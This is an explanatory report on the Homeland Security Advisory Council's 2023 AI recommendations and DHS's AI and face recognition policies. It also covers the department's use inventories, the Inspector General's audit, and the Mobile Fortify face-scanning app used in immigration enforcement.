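# The Homeland Security Advisory Council's 2023 report on the use of AI: rights, safeguards and reception

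## The advisory council, its 2020 biometrics report and the 2023 request for advice on AI

In September 2023 the Homeland Security Advisory Council (HSAC), an outside group that advises the Secretary of Homeland Security, gave the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) a 21-page report on how the department could use artificial intelligence. The report, DHS's *HSAC Artificial Intelligence Mission Focused Subcommittee Final Report* (2023), came from one of the council's subcommittees. According to Potomac Officers Club's *DHS Council Subcommittees Recommend Workforce AI Process Improvements*, the subcommittee proposed a central office to promote AI inside DHS, and the council added an amendment on keeping humans involved in AI decisions.

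DHS runs border control, immigration enforcement, airport screening, disaster relief and civilian cybersecurity. People who encounter its software at a border crossing or an immigration office usually cannot choose a different provider. The advice DHS receives from outsiders about AI therefore matters for these people's rights, but DHS has no legal duty to follow it.

### The council and the law that governs it

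DHS established the council in April 2003, according to *Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2023), the Federal Register notice that renewed its charter. A DHS press release, *DHS Secretary Mullin Appoints Three New Members to Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2026), instead gives the founding date as 19 March 2002. The council is a "discretionary" committee, which exists because successive Secretaries have found it necessary and in the public interest. The charter in force when the AI work began ran from 11 March 2023 to 11 March 2025. An amendment that DHS published in the Federal Register (2022) had given the council two co-chairs and a vice chair, with members serving one to three years.

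The council's membership depends heavily on who runs the department. Alejandro Mayorkas, Secretary under President Biden, dismissed nearly the whole council in 2021 and appointed 33 new members in March 2022. Geneva Sands reported for CNN, in *DHS relaunches independent council after ousting Trump-era officials last year*, that only two earlier members stayed on. John Katko, the senior Republican on the House Homeland Security Committee, objected to the dismissals and warned against turning the council into an "echo chamber". Mayorkas answered that the new membership was bipartisan, which he said disproved the charge.

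The full list, which the nonprofit Girls Who Code published when its chief executive joined, includes many corporate leaders, including the heads of General Motors, Bank of America, Oracle, United Airlines and Duke Energy, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ted Schlein. Four associations of police officers, chiefs and sheriffs each had a seat. Advocates on the council included Janet Murguía of the Latino civil rights group UnidosUS, Wendy Young of Kids in Need of Defense, and Noah Bookbinder of the watchdog Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington. None of the 33 members came from an organization that works mainly on digital privacy or surveillance.

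The next administration changed the council again. DHS's *Notice of Committee Charter Renewal Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2025) cut the maximum membership from 40 to 35 and restored a single chair. President Trump and Secretary Kristi Noem then named new members under Governor Henry McMaster of South Carolina, according to HSToday's *President Trump Announces Appointments to the Homeland Security Advisory Council*. The charter still calls the council's advice nonpartisan and organizationally independent, which is hard to reconcile with the 2026 release's description of members as dedicated to carrying out the President's objectives.

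The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally covers committees that a president or agency sets up or uses and that include at least one person from outside the federal workforce, according to Marchsteiner's overview for Congress, *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. These committees must meet requirements on transparency, open meetings and balanced membership. The U.S. Code provides that, unless a statute or presidential directive says otherwise, agencies may use them "solely for advisory functions", and only the President or a federal officer may decide what to do with a recommendation.

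The U.S. Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022) requires advisory committees to hold open meetings and normally to announce them in the Federal Register. Interested people may attend, appear before the committee or file statements, subject to reasonable rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* notes that anyone may file a written statement, but whether they may speak depends on the agency's guidelines. The committee must keep detailed minutes, and its drafts and working papers must be open to inspection unless a freedom of information exemption applies.

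The council could write what it liked, but the same section gives the department control over when it meets and what it discusses. A federal officer must call or approve every meeting, approve its agenda and attend throughout, and may adjourn it in the public interest. In 2023 that officer was Rebecca Sternhell, a principal deputy assistant secretary at DHS.

### The 2020 AI Strategy

DHS had already made written commitments about AI when it asked the council for advice. Its *U.S. Department of Homeland Security Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, issued on 3 December 2020, set five goals, the last of which was to improve public trust and engagement. Under that goal, DHS promised to make its components (agencies such as Customs and Border Protection) fully consider privacy and civil liberties when they use personal information, and to hold public comment periods "as appropriate".

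Some of the commitments were quite specific. A public communications plan was to identify:

- the intended use of AI and the data needed to train and run it
- the level of human oversight, and which decisions belong to people and which to an algorithm
- how DHS collects, shares and protects information
- how it benchmarks and later audits performance
- how accurate the results are, and how individuals can get redress for errors, improper use or disclosure

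DHS also promised a framework for releasing information about future AI systems and taking public comment on them. Components were to check their systems continually for bias and other unintended outcomes. A new AI Coordination and Advisory Council, made up of DHS's own experts, would mainly support the adoption of AI but would also consider civil rights, civil liberties and privacy.

Exceptions limited these commitments. The communications commitment exempted certain military, law enforcement and intelligence activities, and the disclosure framework allowed "some exceptions for law enforcement activities". Because the department polices borders and enforces immigration law, these exceptions could cover many of the uses people worry about most. The strategy also treated public trust partly as a matter of image. It noted that AI has a negative connotation for many non-experts and listed protection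 against reputational damage among the benefits of trust.

A separate implementation plan was supposed to assign responsibilities and deadlines, but DHS's Inspector General, the department's independent auditor, found that DHS had failed to develop one (Nextgov, *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds*, 2025). The auditor credited DHS with notable progress on AI policy but found its processes for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties insufficient. DHS agreed with the findings.

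### The biometrics report of November 2020

Three weeks before the strategy appeared, the council had finished a report on biometrics, a closely related technology. Biometrics are physical measurements that identify a person, such as fingerprints, iris scans, DNA or the geometry of a face. In April 2020 Acting Secretary Chad Wolf asked a subcommittee how DHS should manage them, including how it could better explain new uses to Congress and the public. The law firm Wiley Rein's summary, *DHS Advisory Committee Issues Report on Biometrics*, repeats the subcommittee's figure that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) screened and took biometrics from about 79 million arriving foreign nationals in fiscal year 2019.

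The council approved the report and its ten recommendations on 12 November 2020. The first was to create a Biometrics Oversight and Coordination Council, chaired by the deputy secretary, with members from the operational components and relevant support offices, according to Defense Daily's *Biometrics Need Elevated Oversight, Coordination At DHS, Panel Says*. Nextgov's *Advisory Committee Recommends DHS Perform Better Outreach Regarding Biometrics Programs* (2020) described the proposed review process. An agency that wanted to use a new biometric, or an existing one in a new way, would submit an implementation plan and a communication plan. The new body would vet both, and the deputy secretary would have to approve before a full rollout. Pilots and emergencies would get a fast track.

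Robert Bonner, a council member and the first commissioner of CBP, gave the reasoning at the meeting. CBP had begun using face recognition to check travelers leaving the country. Bonner thought this was a good and creative solution, but said it "was roundly criticized in the media and on the hill". He said the lesson was to prepare a detailed communication plan before launch.

The subcommittee also looked at bias. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, had tested 189 face-matching algorithms and found that most performed quite differently across demographic groups. After meeting the NIST team, the subcommittee stressed that leading algorithms, including CBP's, showed no statistically significant differences. It also suggested that well-built biometrics might reduce bias from human judgment.

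The subcommittee acknowledged a gap in its report. While it was working, US Citizenship and Immigration Services, another part of DHS, was preparing a rule of about 330 pages to expand the collection of biometrics. The subcommittee had asked to see any such proposals but received none, and its members learned of this one from a news story a few days before publication.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a public interest research group in Washington, criticized this omission in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2020), dated 11 December. It asked the council to set the report aside until the subcommittee had reviewed everything DHS was doing or planning with biometrics. EPIC argued that the missing rule called the completeness of the whole report into question. The report had also left out Immigration and Customs Enforcement's contract with Clearview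 AI, a company that built a face-search tool from billions of photos scraped from websites.

EPIC's second argument disputed the report's explanation for opposition to DHS's use of biometrics. It welcomed better communication, but wrote that privacy and immigration groups objected to the collection and surveillance themselves, not to how DHS had explained them. People cannot change their faces as they would a stolen password. The report stated that there was no evidence of compromised data since DHS's main biometric database began in 1994, yet it also described a breach at a CBP subcontractor that put at least 19 face images on the dark web. The report gave two sentences to the danger of photographing protesters covertly and from a distance. EPIC contrasted that with a Secret Service face recognition pilot around the White House, where the official advice to people who did not want to be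 captured on camera was to avoid the area.

EPIC considered any demographic difference unacceptable, significant or not, and pointed out that nobody outside government had audited CBP's use of the algorithms. DHS's privacy commitments were internal policies without the force of law, and the department could change them. EPIC therefore wanted the council to recommend that DHS stop using face recognition until it was adequately regulated.

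EPIC's criticism of the omissions was well founded, since the subcommittee had conceded the biggest one. EPIC slightly overstated its case in saying that the report was mostly about communication, because the proposed body would have reviewed how a new use would operate as well as how to announce it, and the deputy secretary could have rejected the use. But the body's members would have come from inside DHS, including the agencies that wanted the technology, and nothing in the published accounts of the plan gave people outside the department a part in the decision.

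EPIC's request also arrived a month after the council had voted. The statute lets people file statements but does not require a committee to reopen a matter in response. Mayorkas dissolved the council the following year. In January 2022 the Atlantic Council (2022), a Washington think tank that favored CBP's face recognition programs, was still urging DHS to adopt most of the recommendations.

### The request of March 2023

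Mayorkas turned to the rebuilt council for advice on AI on 27 March 2023. DHS's *Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2023), the official notice of the memorandum, lists six new subcommittees. Two would review DHS's workplaces and workforce skills, one its grant programs, and one its "alternatives to detention", the programs that supervise migrants outside detention centers. The other two would work on the department's AI strategy:

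| Subcommittee | Task |
|---|---|
| Mission Focused | How DHS can best use AI to advance its critical missions |
| Threats and Defense | How adversaries could use AI, and what research and defenses DHS should develop against them |

Neither group was assigned solely to examine how DHS's own AI might affect the people the department screens, investigates or detains. The Mission Focused Subcommittee still addressed rights, and its report refers to using AI in an "ethical, informed, and responsible manner". But the subcommittee understood its assignment as "mission enhancing use cases", and its opening examples are faster processing of migrants, better transportation security, stronger supply chains and the interception of contraband. It would treat civil liberties as a condition on those uses. The schedule was also short, with findings due by mid to late summer.

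### One closed meeting and one open one

DHS scheduled a one-hour virtual meeting on the Threats and Defense report for 29 August 2023 and closed the meeting to the public. According to DHS's *Meeting; Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2023), members would receive a draft containing "For Official Use Only" and "Law Enforcement Sensitive" material, hear a briefing, deliberate and vote.

The advisory committee law allows an agency to close a meeting if its head decides in writing, with reasons, that the meeting falls under one of the exemptions in the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976. Congress wrote that act for agencies run by boards or commissions, according to the definitions in EPIC's *Text of the Government in the Sunshine Act*, but the advisory committee law uses the same exemptions. DHS cited exemptions (c)(7) and (c)(9)(B) and gave the same explanation for both, that the discussion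 would include sensitive operational information and disclosing it could "significantly frustrate implementation of proposed agency actions". The notice did not identify those actions. A department would understandably keep its defenses against hostile AI secret, but outsiders cannot judge how much of the draft needed that protection. DHS invited written comments until 25 August, although commenters could not read the report.

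The council considered the Mission Focused report at an open meeting on 14 September at DHS's headquarters campus in Washington. Members of the public could listen by telephone and speak during a comment period. The council had scheduled two and a half hours for four subcommittee reports, speeches, the swearing-in of a new member and updates on earlier advice.

The timetable in DHS's *Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2023), the notice for that meeting, still made informed comment difficult. Written comments and registrations to listen were both due by 5 p.m. on 13 September, and DHS would send the draft reports to registered participants only after that deadline. Anyone relying on DHS for the drafts had to write about the AI report before seeing it, or read it overnight and hope for a turn to speak the next afternoon.

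## What the subcommittee recommended and how the council voted

Bennet (2023) reported in *DHS Advisory Council Approves Recommendations on AI Use, Workforce Development, Grant Program* that the council approved the Mission Focused report at its open meeting on 14 September 2023, along with reports on homeland security grants and the DHS workforce. Bennet does not give vote counts for any of the three.

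The Federal Register notice had listed four drafts for a vote. The fourth, on alternatives to detention, is missing from Bennet's account and from the headline of DHS's announcement, which is preserved in HDIAC's *Homeland Security Advisory Council Meets and Reports Findings on Artificial Intelligence*. Neither source explains what happened to it. The draft report covered programs where software already affected migrants directly. *Automating Deportation* (Mao, Shah and colleagues, 2024), a study by immigrant rights advocates, describes two scoring tools at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) that appear to use AI. ICE uses them in deciding whether to release people from detention and how closely to monitor them electronically afterwards.

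The account below of the Mission Focused report draws on its opening paragraph and trade press summaries, not the full 21 pages, so the report may cover subjects missing here. Neither Bennet nor Potomac Officers Club names the members who wrote it, the people they interviewed or the DHS systems they examined. Together, the two outlets describe one recommendation from the subcommittee, for a central AI office, and one amendment from the full council, on human involvement. They don't give the other recommendations, their order or the reasons for them.

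The opening paragraph of DHS's published extract describes the 2020 AI Strategy, the subcommittee's starting point, as a "comprehensive plan" that dealt with workforce development, investment and the public's trust in AI. That description was generous, given that DHS never produced the separate implementation plan the strategy had promised.

### The central AI office

The two press summaries describe the proposed office differently. Potomac Officers Club says it would promote the use of AI inside the department. Bennet says it would be able to enforce policy and would draw on DHS data systems and "data lakes" (large stores of raw data from many sources) to make operations more efficient. One office could both promote AI and enforce policy, but the two jobs conflict. If DHS judges the office by how much AI its agencies adopt, the office has a reason to approve a doubtful system, while enforcement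 sometimes means stopping a system that an agency badly wants.

Neither summary explains how the office would enforce anything. If CBP, the border agency, wanted a new model for choosing which vehicles to search, the office would first have to know that the model existed. It would then need the test results, the authority to set conditions, and some way to keep the model out of use until CBP met them. CBP has its own leadership and operational priorities, so a right to be consulted would not be enough.

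Even the first of these powers would have been new in practice. Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* reports that DHS's Inspector General later found the department and its agencies had no formal process to identify, review and validate the data in their mandatory AI reporting. A central office that relied on those reports would be enforcing policy from a list it could not trust, so it would need the right to demand records from the agencies and check them.

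The power to stop a system could come from authority that DHS already had. On the day of the council's vote, Eric Hysen, the department's chief information officer, told a House subcommittee that his role drew on laws about how agencies manage, buy and secure technology, such as the Clinger-Cohen Act (Hysen, 2023, *How are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?*). An AI office under the chief information officer could use his existing authority over technology projects. A separate office would need the Secretary to give it comparable powers over the agencies, or it would end up only writing guidance.

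Combining records from several agencies may help an officer find a smuggler, but it can also mean that information a person gave for one purpose, such as a work permit application, is used for another, such as enforcement. Bennet's summary presents access to this data as a gain in efficiency and mentions no limit on it. If one office both built tools on the combined data and decided whether combining it was proper, it would be judging its own projects. DHS's Privacy Office and its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties (CRCL) could act as a check, but the summaries mention no role for them in the proposal.

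On the day of the vote, before it could have acted on the council's advice, DHS named Hysen its first Chief AI Officer, a position with some of these functions. He remained chief information officer. DHS (2023) announced that he would promote AI innovation and safety and advise the department's leaders, but did not mention any new power to block a system. The job as announced was therefore closer to the office that Potomac Officers Club described than to Bennet's.

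Hysen was also in a position to judge the recommendation because he co-chaired the AI Task Force, an internal group Mayorkas had created in April. According to Security Magazine's *New DHS task force will use AI to mitigate threats*, the task force was responsible for reviewing the council's AI findings and implementing them "where appropriate". Hysen was a sensible reviewer because he knew the department's systems well. But the proposal to centralize authority over AI also affected his own job, and the published arrangements gave no outsider a part in the review.

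Hysen later warned against creating a head of AI "in isolation" and predicted that the share of software involving AI would approach 100 percent, according to MeriTalk's *DHS CAIO Aims for National Leadership in AI Tech* (2024). If he was right, such an office would eventually have to review almost all the software in an organization of 260,000 people if it reviewed every use of AI. It would have to concentrate on the uses that can do the most harm, but neither summary of the report includes a test for identifying them.

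A White House rule of March 2024 offers one possible model of stronger powers. It required agencies to suspend or end AI uses that affected people's rights and did not meet minimum safeguards by 1 December 2024. Mao and colleagues point out that the rule also let an agency's Chief AI Officer waive those safeguards, for example by excusing the agency from offering people an alternative to AI if this caused it "undue hardship". They feared that generous waivers would make the obligations meaningless. The office the subcommittee proposed would have the same weakness if its head could both enforce the rules and grant exceptions without anyone outside DHS seeing them.

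### The amendment on human involvement

Potomac Officers Club, citing a press release, reported that the full council's amendment maintained human involvement in AI decision-making. The council evidently thought the draft needed more on this point. The public description of the amendment is limited to that one sentence, which does not specify which decisions need a person, when that person must act, or what authority and information the person must have.

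This vagueness matters because "human involvement" could mean that a person must approve an AI system's output before it takes effect, or that the output takes effect automatically unless a person overturns it.

Hysen testified that more than 40,000 passenger vehicles a day pass through the San Ysidro border crossing in San Diego, and that the officer at the first booth has less than a minute to assess each one. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a model flags one in every hundred of 40,000 vehicles for a full search, or 400 a day, and officers are too busy to consider 100 of those alerts.

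If an officer must approve each alert, those 100 drivers continue on their way, because an alert alone does not trigger a search. If the system sends every flagged car to be searched unless an officer cancels the referral, all 100 drivers face a search that no person decided on. The approval rule protects drivers better against mistaken alerts, while the override rule catches more smugglers when officers are overloaded but subjects the innocent drivers among the 100 to searches.

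The approval rule has no advantage if officers simply accept the model's suggestions. If they have time to press a button for all 400 alerts but not to question them, they would send 400 cars to be searched under either rule. For approval to be a meaningful check, officers need to know why the model flagged a car, because they cannot confirm an unusual pattern in its crossing history by looking through the window. They also need to be free to disagree without being blamed if the car turns out to contain drugs.

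In the real case that Hysen described to Congress, the officer's role was closer to approval. A CBP model flagged a car's crossing history in less than 1.4 seconds. An officer considered the alert and sent the car for further inspection, which found more than 75 kilograms of narcotics. Hysen said that referrals from these models had led to 240 seizures so far that year. He did not say how many referrals had turned up nothing, so his figures cannot show how often officers' judgment protected innocent drivers or whether officers usually just followed the alert.

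DHS planned a much smaller role for people in cargo inspection. Hysen said that having staff review every scan would either slow trade dramatically or require a massive increase in hiring. AI would do the first review, and staff would concentrate on riskier shipments. If the amendment required human approval of every output, it would rule out this plan. If it only gave people the right to overturn outputs, it would technically allow the plan, but staff could not overturn the clearance of scans they never saw.

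The amendment as reported could fit the car inspection, the cargo plan, or a system that searches every flagged car automatically, since all of them involve people at some point. DHS could probably have accepted it without changing anything. Wilson (2023), in *DOD, DHS Officials Say Human Oversight Key To AI Utilization*, reported that officials from both departments said on the day of the vote that human decision-making would remain a key part of their use of AI. A stricter amendment would have named decisions that AI may never make alone, such as detaining someone or refusing an asylum claim.

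### Testing, transparency and outside checks

The press summaries include no subcommittee recommendations on testing, transparency, outside oversight or face recognition, and neither does the opening paragraph. On governance, the summaries include the proposed central office, which the Secretary would have had to create, but no deadline, budget or list of powers for it.

The lack of any documented request on testing is the most serious of these gaps, because human involvement cannot make up for it. An officer sees one car at a time and cannot tell whether a model flags drivers of one nationality more often than others with the same risk. Before deployment, CBP could run the model on past crossings with known results and compare its errors across groups. After deployment, CBP would need to record the searches that found nothing and search a random sample of cars the model had not flagged.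 Without that sample, it would learn very little about the smugglers the model missed. Requiring such tests of every agency would have been a good use of a central office's enforcement powers.

Transparency would also have depended on the agencies. Hysen told Congress that DHS had published 41 uses of AI in its AI use case inventory, the public list that each federal agency must keep. A driver cannot learn from a list of uses that an algorithm prompted the search of their car, or how to challenge a mistake. FedScoop's *AI transparency creates ‘big cultural challenge’ for parts of DHS* reported that Hysen called transparency "critical to get right", especially in law enforcement and national security, and that he expected friction in parts of the department that do not usually work in the open.

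The report's opening paragraph mentions public trust only as one of the subjects of the 2020 strategy, without making a new request about it or assigning anyone a task. The one recommendation on record would have put more authority inside DHS rather than with an outside overseer. The council could not provide outside oversight itself because it can only advise.

Face recognition would have been an obvious subject, given the council's biometrics report three years earlier. DHS announced its own rule on the technology on the day of the vote, but it credited the AI Task Force with writing it and attributed none of it to the council.

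### Faster processing and the people who bear the errors

The subcommittee expected gains from AI only if it was used ethically and responsibly. Its opening paragraph does not specify an unacceptable error rate, identify any use that DHS should reject, or weigh the gains against particular harms.

Two of those gains, faster processing of migrants and the interception of contraband, carry quite different risks. A mistaken alert at the border might subject an innocent driver to an hour's delay and an unpleasant search, while a mistake in an immigration case can deny someone protection from persecution. Hysen testified that US Citizenship and Immigration Services would use AI to help officers process simpler applications faster and spend more time on higher-risk ones. Most applicants could benefit, but an applicant whom the software wrongly marks as risky may wait longer and face an already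 suspicious officer, even as the agency's average processing time falls.

Mao and colleagues describe one tool of this kind, Asylum Text Analytics, which searches millions of applications for asylum and related protection for signs of fraud. Having an officer make the final decision on such a case satisfies the council's amendment as reported. But the applicant may never learn that software flagged the case, and so may have no chance to explain, for instance, why their statement resembles someone else's.

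## The department's AI and face recognition rules, and how they were applied

Hysen and Dimitri Kusnezov, the under secretary for science and technology, co-chaired the AI Task Force, which was to review the council's advice and carry it out where appropriate. Its Responsible Use Group, led by CRCL, assessed the risks that the task force's own projects posed to individual rights.

On 14 September 2023, the day of the council's vote, DHS announced two policies that the task force had already written. Policy Statement 139-06 covered AI in general, and Directive 026-11 covered face recognition and face capture. Face capture means detecting a face and recording an image of it for possible comparison later.

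The dates make it unlikely that either policy was a response to the council's report. Hysen (2023) told Congress in *Testimony of Eric Hysen* that Mayorkas had signed the AI policy in August and that the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023 had required it. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website* dates the face recognition directive 11 September. The task force could have read the subcommittee's draft over the summer, but DHS did not claim that it had.

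### The September 2023 AI policy

The AI policy consisted mostly of principles. Its main commitments, as quoted by HSToday, were to use AI only where it made the department's work more effective, not to build systems on the "inappropriate consideration" of race, religion, nationality and other traits, and not to use AI for "improper" large-scale surveillance. DHS could hardly have promised to ignore nationality altogether, since it enforces immigration law. But words like "inappropriate" do little to settle a dispute, because an agency that wants a system will usually think its purpose is proper.

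DHS's two promises of further work were more useful. It would write an AI Risk Management Framework for evaluating every use early in its life, with extra advice and oversight for the riskier ones, and issue a formal directive on AI within 12 months. A working group of six senior officials, including Hysen and the heads of the Privacy Office and CRCL, would draft recommendations for a lasting policy and advise agencies on risks in the meantime. A good framework could have included a test for identifying the most harmful uses.

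### What Directive 026-11 required

The face recognition directive was much more concrete. It required DHS to test every use of the technology for unintended bias and disparate impact, review all existing uses, and keep testing systems against performance goals. The law firm Perkins Coie lists international technical standards and NIST guidelines among the benchmarks.

Such tests can show that an algorithm makes more mistakes on one group's faces than on another's. They are less useful for predicting how it will perform on a badly lit photo that an officer takes on a street, and they do not account for who is in the database. If a database holds far more photos of one group, more of the wrong matches will tend to come from that group, even if the algorithm is equally accurate on every face.

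The directive also gave US citizens a right to opt out of face recognition in specific uses outside law enforcement. Noncitizens, including permanent residents, had no such right. However, Hysen told Congress that any passenger could decline the face matching that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) was introducing for some airline travelers. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP issues final rule to collect biometric information from noncitizens* describes an October 2025 rule that lets DHS photograph all noncitizens who enter or leave the country, including children under 14 and people over 79, who were previously exempt.

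A third provision allowed a face recognition match to start an investigation but barred agencies from taking enforcement action based on the match alone. The passages that HSToday quotes set no minimum for the additional evidence an agency needed. A fingerprint match would be strong confirmation. An officer's impression that someone looked nervous would be very weak, but an agency could argue that it satisfied the rule. The provision applied only after a scan, so it did not limit whom an officer could stop and photograph.

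A separate clause barred DHS from using the technology for indiscriminate tracking, or to target people "solely" for exercising their constitutional rights. The word "solely" meant that an agency could still target someone if it had a second reason, such as an allegation that a protester had obstructed an officer.

Finally, the Privacy Office, CRCL and the office of the chief information officer would review every new use. But according to HSToday, only the chief information officer could approve one, in coordination with the head of the agency that wanted it. In September 2023 that officer was Hysen, whose new second job included promoting AI. In urgent circumstances he could approve a new use for 30 days and only had to notify the privacy, civil rights and policy officials. The agency had to start its compliance work within those 30 days but did not have to finish it by then.

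All of these reviewers worked for the Secretary, who could also withdraw the directive without asking Congress.

### The inventories and the face recognition tests

DHS's public list of AI uses was unreliable at first. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the list's two cybersecurity entries and found that one was not AI (GAO, 2024). DHS had no process for checking whether the systems listed were AI. It also hadn't ensured that the data behind the other system was reliable.

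In 2024, the department released its AI Roadmap and hired specialists for its AI Corps. FedScoop reported that it had hired 31 people for the corps since February. The department's December 2024 inventory listed 158 active uses of AI, up from the 41 Hysen cited in September 2023. DHS (2024) called the inventory its most comprehensive so far, so part of the increase probably came from fuller reporting. The department also said it had met the stricter standard wherever its own AI rules differed from the White House's March 2024 rule.

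The entries had also become more useful. According to DHS (2025), each one recorded whether the department thought the use might affect the public's rights or safety, which risks it had identified, what it had done about them, and whether the system involved face recognition or face capture.

In January 2025 DHS published a face recognition report required by the directive. According to Biometric Update, it contained performance reviews of eight priority uses, based on direct testing, operational statistics and outside test results. The reviewers compared demographic groups where they could. The main result, quoted by HSToday, was that fully operational systems, such as identity checks at airports and ports of entry, worked more than 99 percent of the time on average and did very well across diverse groups.

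This is the best evidence that the directive changed what DHS did, and it is a good result for airport checks. It is much weaker evidence about other settings, because travelers at a checkpoint stand still and look at the camera, and the system often compares them with a passport or visa photo. An average can also hide one poor system among several good ones, and the share of the time that a system "worked" does not measure how often its matches named the wrong person.

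### The Inspector General's audit

The Inspector General's audit was more critical, finding that the offices responsible for checking compliance were short of resources and lacked basic procedures. The audit was dated 30 January 2025 and made 20 recommendations, according to *DHS OIG Publishes Report on DHS’s Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA).

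Biometric Update reported that the Privacy Office had no formal process for identifying which systems needed a privacy compliance review, deciding which to review first, or tracking reviews to completion. DHS's own check in 2024 found several incomplete reviews, including some of generative AI tools. CRCL had drafted a framework for assessing AI's risks to civil rights but had not finalized it, and it had no formal process for continuing oversight.

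One of the auditor's recommendations was that the AI Policy Working Group develop an AI Risk Management Framework, which DHS had promised sixteen months earlier, in September 2023.

The inventory also had a serious gap. DHS initially left 66 uses out of its mandatory reporting, including ICE's face recognition system, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). That system was one of the most contested in the department, and without it the inventory was of little use for public scrutiny.

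The audit was dated ten days after the new administration took office. DHS accepted its findings, but different people would decide whether to act on them.

### Whether the directive is still in force

Within weeks, the text of Directive 026-11 disappeared from the DHS website. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project found that it was still there on 14 February 2025 but gone shortly afterwards. DHS's page about the directive is now labelled "archived content".

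The question came up that spring while staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, were studying TSA's face recognition. EPIC's *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA’s Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025) summarizes their findings that DHS's chief privacy officer had not carried out the compliance review of TSA's program that the directive required, and that TSA had not disclosed a schedule for such reviews. So DHS had neglected one of the directive's safeguards even in a program that passengers could decline. The staff recommended that DHS state whether the directive was still controlling policy.

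A DHS spokesperson later described the removal as routine website maintenance and denied any change in policy, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy*. WIRED's February 2026 reporting, quoted in Techdirt's *ICE, CBP Knew Facial Recognition App Couldn’t Do What DHS Says*, contradicts this. WIRED cited records showing that DHS had quietly removed department-wide limits on face recognition and dismantled its centralized privacy reviews. Those changes enabled the hasty approval in May 2025 of a new app for immigration officers.

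WIRED's account is more persuasive because it rests on internal records and fits how officers then used the app. But the quoted passage doesn't name the directive, and DHS may never have formally rescinded it, so its legal status remains unclear. In practice, there is little sign that the directive restrains anyone doing immigration enforcement.

### Mobile Fortify

CBP developed the app, called Mobile Fortify, and made it available to ICE, whose officers point a phone at someone during an encounter to identify them and check whether they are allowed to be in the country. An internal document that 404 Media obtained shows that people cannot decline a scan and that DHS keeps the photos for 15 years, including those of US citizens. The directive had never given people the right to opt out in law enforcement encounters, so denying them that choice did not itself break it. The app is harder to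 reconcile with the rules on testing, enforcement and review.

The January 2025 test results offer little reassurance here, because searching a huge database is harder than checking a traveler at an airport. If an algorithm wrongly matched two strangers once in every 100 million comparisons (an invented figure), the error would almost never matter at a checkpoint that compares a traveler with the single photo on an ID. A search through 200 million photos of other people would produce two wrong matches on average. DHS could set a stricter threshold for a match, but the app would then miss more of the people it should recognize. Someone whose photo isn't in the database can only get a wrong match or no match.

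The real databases are at least that large. Biometric Update reported that the internal document described more than 200 million images. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that the government databases behind the app held more than 1.2 billion. Bloomberg also reported that agents were pulling images while detaining American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants, the kind of use that the directive's clause on constitutional rights was meant to restrain.

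At least one error is on record. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports a CBP official's testimony that the app returned two different names, both wrong, for a woman whom officers had detained in a raid. One case is not enough to estimate an error rate. The conflicting names showed that at least one was wrong, but an officer who scanned her only once would not have had that warning.

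Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had described a match as a "definitive determination" of a person's status that takes precedence even over a birth certificate. Officers who follow that view would give the match more weight than the evidence the directive would have sent them to look for. This would defeat the ban on relying on a match alone, even if the officer's file listed other evidence.

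The privacy review was limited. DHS completed a Privacy Threshold Analysis, a short initial check of whether a system needs closer review. According to Biometric Update, this check can lead to a full Privacy Impact Assessment and a public notice about the records DHS will keep. Techdirt's *Facial Recognition Tech Used To Hunt Migrants*, drawing on WIRED, reported in its headline that DHS deployed the app without the required privacy paperwork.

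DHS has since extended the technology to local police who work on ICE's behalf. A related app, the ICE Task Force Module, lets them scan the faces of people they stop and compare the scans with more than 250 million government records, according to Michigan Public's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026). The Immigration Policy Tracking Project gives the app's launch date as 24 September 2025. The threshold analysis that describes the app became public only in June 2026.

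ICE also buys access to private photo collections. In September 2025 it signed a follow-on contract, reportedly worth $9.2 million in total, with the face-search company Clearview AI.

### The January 2026 inventory and the White House rules

DHS published its next inventory on 28 January 2026. Nextgov counted 238 uses, 86 of them for law enforcement, more than for any other purpose. CBP reported 49 of those 86 and ICE 29. ICE's total across all purposes nearly doubled in a year, to 51. The growth in law enforcement uses is harder to measure because DHS had changed its categories since 2024, when it listed 70 uses under "law and justice".

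The inventory followed an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office that sets the current rules for AI in federal agencies. The memorandum's strictest requirements apply only to "high impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on someone's rights or safety.

This definition is in one respect broader than the directive's ban on relying on a match alone, because a face match can be a principal basis for an arrest even when the officer has other evidence. Its weakness is that it depends heavily on how an agency describes its own process. For example, a tool that sorts tips from the public can influence whom ICE investigates, but ICE could argue that the investigator's judgment, not the ranking, was the principal basis for opening a case. DHS classified 35 of the 86 law enforcement uses as high impact.

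### The oversight offices and the council since 2025

The offices that would have to question such classifications were already struggling before the change of administration. In December 2025 the Privacy Office ordered staff to mark all future threshold analyses as drafts to exempt them from freedom of information requests, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, citing WIRED. DHS reportedly removed several career privacy and records officials at CBP who objected that this was illegal. Much of what the public knows about Mobile Fortify comes from a threshold analysis.

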